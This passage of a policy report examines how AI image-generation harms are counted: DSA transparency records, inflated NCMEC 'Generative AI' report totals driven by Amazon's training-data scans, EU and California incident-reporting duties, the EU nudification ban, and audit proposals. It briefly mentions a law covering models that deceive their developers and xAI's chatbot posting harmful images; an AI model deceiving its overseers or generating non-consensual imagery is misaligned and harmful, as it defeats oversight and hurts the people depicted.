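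Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the rules of 31 online services into the 17 categories. The model used the catch-all for 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category, although it faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because the one person who checked a sample agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels. The overlap in the definitions is much stronger evidence, because anyone can check it by reading them.

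Ranucci and colleagues also cite an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that over 99.8% of the records give a breach of the platform's terms, not of a law, as the reason for the decision. They sometimes treat this as the share of records in the catch-all category. But the reason and the category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms and still choose a specific category.

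Leaving fields optional makes company reports even harder to compare. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that only 3 of 16 very large online platforms recorded the language of the content.

A single company's figures can also be hard to compare over time. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) adds up the categories in Instagram's first four DSA reports, all of which came before the standard template. In the first report, the categories covered 4.9 million removals, but the stated total was 76.3 million. Much of the difference may have been spam, which had no row of its own until the second report, where it accounted for 29.6 million removals.

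The third report listed 110,226 removals for child sexual exploitation, but the fourth had no row for that category. The count for child endangerment and nudity also fell, from 133,229 to 84,166. A reader can't tell whether Instagram found less of this material or filed it elsewhere.

### One checkbox at NCMEC

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI".

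NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (September 2025) records 440,419 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. The New York Times put the number for the first half of 2025 at 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had scanned the data it planned to train its models on for matches with known abuse images of real children. At least 78% of all the reports therefore involved no AI-generated material. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the AI label on a file means someone believes the content is AI-generated, but companies also ticked the AI box for written requests and for known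 images that users had uploaded with a prompt.

Most of Amazon's reports turned out not to involve abuse images of any kind. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it filed 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025. After people reviewed them, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives.

NCMEC has published two totals for AI-related reports in 2025. In March 2026, NCMEC's *The work never stops* put the number at more than 1.5 million. An early version of NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gave the same total with a breakdown, and NCMEC later revised the page. All figures in the table are rounded down.

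| AI-related reports for 2025 | Early version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Left out |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse material | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no prompt included | 145,000 | 145,000 |
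| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unknown | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 400,000 |

The total for 2024 was 67,000, so Amazon's scans account for about three-quarters of the original rise. Without them, reports still rose about sixfold, but the 2024 total may also include reports from Amazon's scans. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and Amazon says it created that account to report what it found in data for AI projects. If those reports also had the AI box ticked, everyone else filed about 36,000 in 2024, and their reports rose about elevenfold. NCMEC's revised page still gives 67,000 for 2024.

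It is also unclear how many of the remaining 400,000 reports involved generated images. In about half of them, NCMEC couldn't tell what role AI had played. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. That number is the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the row for abuse files with no prompt. Only about 7,000 reports clearly describe someone generating or possessing such material.

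The rise looks very different if one compares the first and last totals. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes an index in which Childlight, a child safety institute, calculated an increase of more than 8,400% since 2023. Childlight warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material, and recommended separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two.

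There is better evidence that AI-generated abuse imagery is increasing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is about 2.8 times as many per month. The foundation's analysts assess the images, so companies' use of a checkbox can't have caused the rise, although a change in where the analysts searched could have.

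Better categories would help NCMEC only if companies filled them in. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed reporting system, but also that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes. Companies can already mark individual files as AI-generated, but between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff marked more than 158,000. Companies have had this option only since October 2023, but that can't explain most of the 14-fold gap.

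### What the rules require

Few companies have a legal duty to report the harms that image generators most often cause. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, built on its definition of an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework has fields for whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether someone misused it on purpose, and which groups were harmed, such as children or businesses. Governments and companies can use this format, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file a report.

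The EU's AI Act does create a duty. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

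Companies have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The fake nude of the nurse might qualify as serious harm to health or as a breach of her fundamental rights, and in either case the company would have 15 days to report it.

However, these deadlines are for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. A general-purpose image editor doesn't obviously belong to either group. The Commission has a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models, some of which make images. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European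 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers even fewer image harms. Its "critical safety incidents" are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nothing that happened to the nurse is on this list. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

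### How the EU defines a nudification system

The EU also bans some of these products under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban's three new provisions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

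The ban targets AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content showing people who haven't consented to it. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers companies that put a system on the EU market to create such content, and companies that market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A third provision concerns deployers, who use the systems. The AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the man who made the picture of the nurse probably isn't one, though other laws may apply to him.

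An app that advertises undressing people falls under the purpose test, and a regulator can establish that without counting its images. The editor in the nurse's case has many legitimate uses, so a regulator would have to show that its safety measures weren't reasonable. The obvious way to do this is to compare its failure rate with its rivals'. The ban therefore makes comparable failure rates more valuable, but the published summaries give no rate that would count as reasonable.

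### A template for any incident

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that would cover many more image harms than current laws do. A company would file an initial report, follow-up reports and a final report, all under one incident number issued by an outside body. It would mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. It could select several types of harm, including psychological, financial and reputational harm and privacy violations. The template has separate fields for users and non-users, so the nurse would appear as one harmed non-user.

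The template has no field for consent or for whether the picture shows a real person, and it puts all generators in one "content generation" box. It also treats an incident as over when the system works normally again, so a company that fixed its filter on Tuesday would enter Tuesday as the end date, even if the nurse's colleagues were still passing the picture around.

Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point and do not report testing whether two companies would complete it the same way. Each completed form describes one incident, so a regulator would also need figures on how much people use each product to calculate a rate of harm.

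### What image companies publish

The public figures from image companies use different units, and none of them gives a rate of harm in ordinary use.

| Company | Public figure | Unit | Total available for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.09% for one image model | Test prompt that ends with a forbidden image on screen | Prompts written to provoke such images |
| OpenAI | 75,027 in the first half of 2025 | Report to NCMEC | None |
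| Google | No rate for its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite image model | – | None |
| Amazon | 4,376 confirmed in 2025 | Item in training data | "Billions" of items scanned |
| X | 126 by March 2026 | Post removed after reports from Canada | None |

A report from OpenAI to NCMEC may concern a file that the user already had and uploaded to ChatGPT, so the number of reports isn't a count of images its models made. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a WIRED article reposted by Briefly, is the source for that number. It adds that Google publishes its own NCMEC reports without stating what share is related to AI.

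Amazon's annual disclosure mixes several units: reports for the company as a whole, images and accounts for Amazon Photos, and notifications for outside hotlines. Amazon also says it isn't aware of any case in which its models generated child abuse material. This is reassuring only if Amazon checked a large share of what its models produce, and it doesn't disclose that share.

Companies also differ widely in how much detail they give about their monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described monitoring of outputs. The other five, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, made commitments that were vague or lacked detail. xAI was among the six, and its chatbot still posted the Grok images, so a clear policy is poor evidence of a low rate of harm.

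### Why a careful company can look the worst

Amazon is an extreme example of a common problem. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), said that the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. As a result, it filed more AI-related reports than everyone else combined, and news readers could easily have concluded that its products made the most abuse imagery. A company that trained on the same data without scanning it would have reported nothing.

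Shared categories don't make company reports comparable. Two companies could classify any picture the same way, but one that checks every output will still report far more cases than one that waits for complaints. If a regulator or newspaper treats the first company as the worse one, its managers have a good reason to check fewer outputs next year.

Legal duties can also encourage bad reporting. US companies have to report abuse material only once they know about it, so a company that doesn't search has less to report. If it does search, missing a real case could be disastrous for it, while a false alarm does it little harm. Most of the burden of a false alarm falls on NCMEC, whose staff have to deal with the report.

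Publicity can push companies to write better reports. NCMEC lists companies whose reports usually contain too little information to show where an offence took place. The 2025 list has 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, xAI and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in early 2026. The improvement can't be attributed to the list alone, since Amazon also faced press coverage and questions from a senator. It will make the 2026 figures harder to compare with those for 2025.

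To make searching less damaging to a company's reputation, a regulator could publish, next to each count, the share of outputs the company checked and the share of its flags that human reviewers confirmed. Readers could then see when a high count came from a wide search.

### Giving every product the same test

The simplest way to remove differences in both coding and effort is for an outside body to run the same prompts through every product and have one panel code the results. Friedrich and colleagues found that four classifiers ranked the main models in the same order, which suggests that such a test could show which product is worse, even if the exact rates depend on the coding rules.

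Having a panel rate images from each product needn't be expensive. The DIVE researchers paid about 45 cents per rating, so five ratings for each of 1,000 images would cost about $2,250 per product. Recruiting the panel, checking its work and supporting people who view disturbing material would cost extra.

Companies could learn the prompts and train their products to pass, so the testers would have to keep most prompts secret and replace some each year, while reusing enough to compare results across years. Testing an image editor also requires photographs of real people, so the testers would need adults who agree to let strangers try to make nude pictures of them. Ordinary auditors can't lawfully try to produce child abuse imagery, so only specially authorised testers could cover that category.

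A test also can't show how often people try to abuse a product. An image editor whose safeguards fail one time in a hundred may hurt more people than one whose safeguards fail one time in ten, if far more people try to use it to target women they know.

### Having outsiders recode the cases

To check a company's figures on real use, outsiders can recode a random sample of its cases without seeing the company's codes or knowing which company they came from. They also need a sample of the images that the company judged harmless. In this invented example, two companies' products each made a million images:

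| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Images the company coded as violations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that outsiders confirm | 45% | 90% |
| Confirmed violations | 900 | 900 |
| Violations that outsiders find among the other images | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Missed violations, scaled up | about 100 | about 1,100 |
| Estimated total | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |

Company A reported twice as many violations as company B but actually had half as many. Outsiders who recoded only the reported cases would have concluded that the two companies had the same number.

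Checking the sample of supposedly harmless images takes the most work. If outsiders viewed 10,000 from each company, they would expect to find one violation at A and 11 at B. Those counts are enough to suggest a difference but far too small to measure it well. The outsiders could improve the estimate by drawing more of the sample from images that a classifier rated suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

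Amazon reviewed its reports and reduced more than a million suspected cases to 4,376. Because Amazon did the review itself and knew where the cases came from, outsiders can't tell whether they would have confirmed the same ones.

Privacy is the most serious objection to blind recoding. The nurse never agreed to let auditors see the picture, and a random sample would also expose private images of people who had done nothing wrong. Removing names doesn't fully protect them because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, researchers have shown that sensitive details can sometimes be recovered from such data. Blurring faces helps, but it can stop coders from telling whether a picture shows a real person.

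Some of these risks are manageable. A small group of vetted coders could work on the company's own systems and keep no copies, and software could do the first sorting. Child abuse images should go only to organisations with legal authority to view them. For cases that victims have reported, coders could often use the written description without opening the image.

Regulators can catch the worst errors without opening any images. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes checking platforms' reports against the public database and against their internal data. Comparing two public totals was enough to expose Snapchat's and YouTube's gaps. The European Commission could also use software to reject badly formatted reports, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. But a correctly formatted record can still be wrong. X's misuse of the "synthetic media" label would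 pass a format check because the label is a valid entry. Only checking the content or flagging an implausible total would catch it.

### Publishing the right denominator

A company could publish the number of images its product made, so that readers can turn counts into rates. It should also state how many of those were edits of uploaded photographs of people, because the choice of total can reverse a ranking. Two invented companies have coded fake nudes by the same rules:

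| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 100 million | 10 million |
| Edits of photographs of people | 2 million | 5 million |
| Fake nudes of real people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Per million images | 10 | 50 |
| Per million edits of people | 500 | 100 |

When someone edits a photograph of a person, company C's product is five times as likely as company D's to produce a fake nude. It still looks safer per image because most of its users make other kinds of images.

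Companies may object that usage figures reveal too much to competitors. They could give exact numbers to a regulator and publish rounded ones, or publish only the rates once an auditor has checked the totals. Totals pose little privacy risk because they don't identify anyone, although counting edits of people requires software that recognises when a photograph shows a person.

The user counts used as denominators also need checking. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even with correct user counts, rates aren't comparable if companies count records differently. In half a year, Pinterest filed about two DSA records per monthly user, while X filed about one for every 300. A difference in user behavior is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

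### Keeping old and new figures apart

Each version of the categories needs a date, as in medicine's dictionary of adverse events. Whenever the categories change, companies should code the same sample of cases under both the old and new versions. If Instagram had done this for its fourth report, readers could have seen which categories the child exploitation cases had moved to.

Coding a sample twice takes extra work, but only in years when the definitions change. Small companies could instead use a conversion table from the body that maintains the categories. A stronger objection is that people who want an unbroken series may resist fixing a bad category. Publishing the old and new figures side by side for a year or two reduces that resistance. The extra coding adds little privacy risk if the same coders use the same sample for both sets of definitions.

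Corrections to old figures need to include the original number and the reason for the change. NCMEC was right to remove Amazon's retracted reports from its 2025 total, but its revised page gives only the new number. Two journalists can now cite NCMEC for the same year and give totals that differ by more than a million.
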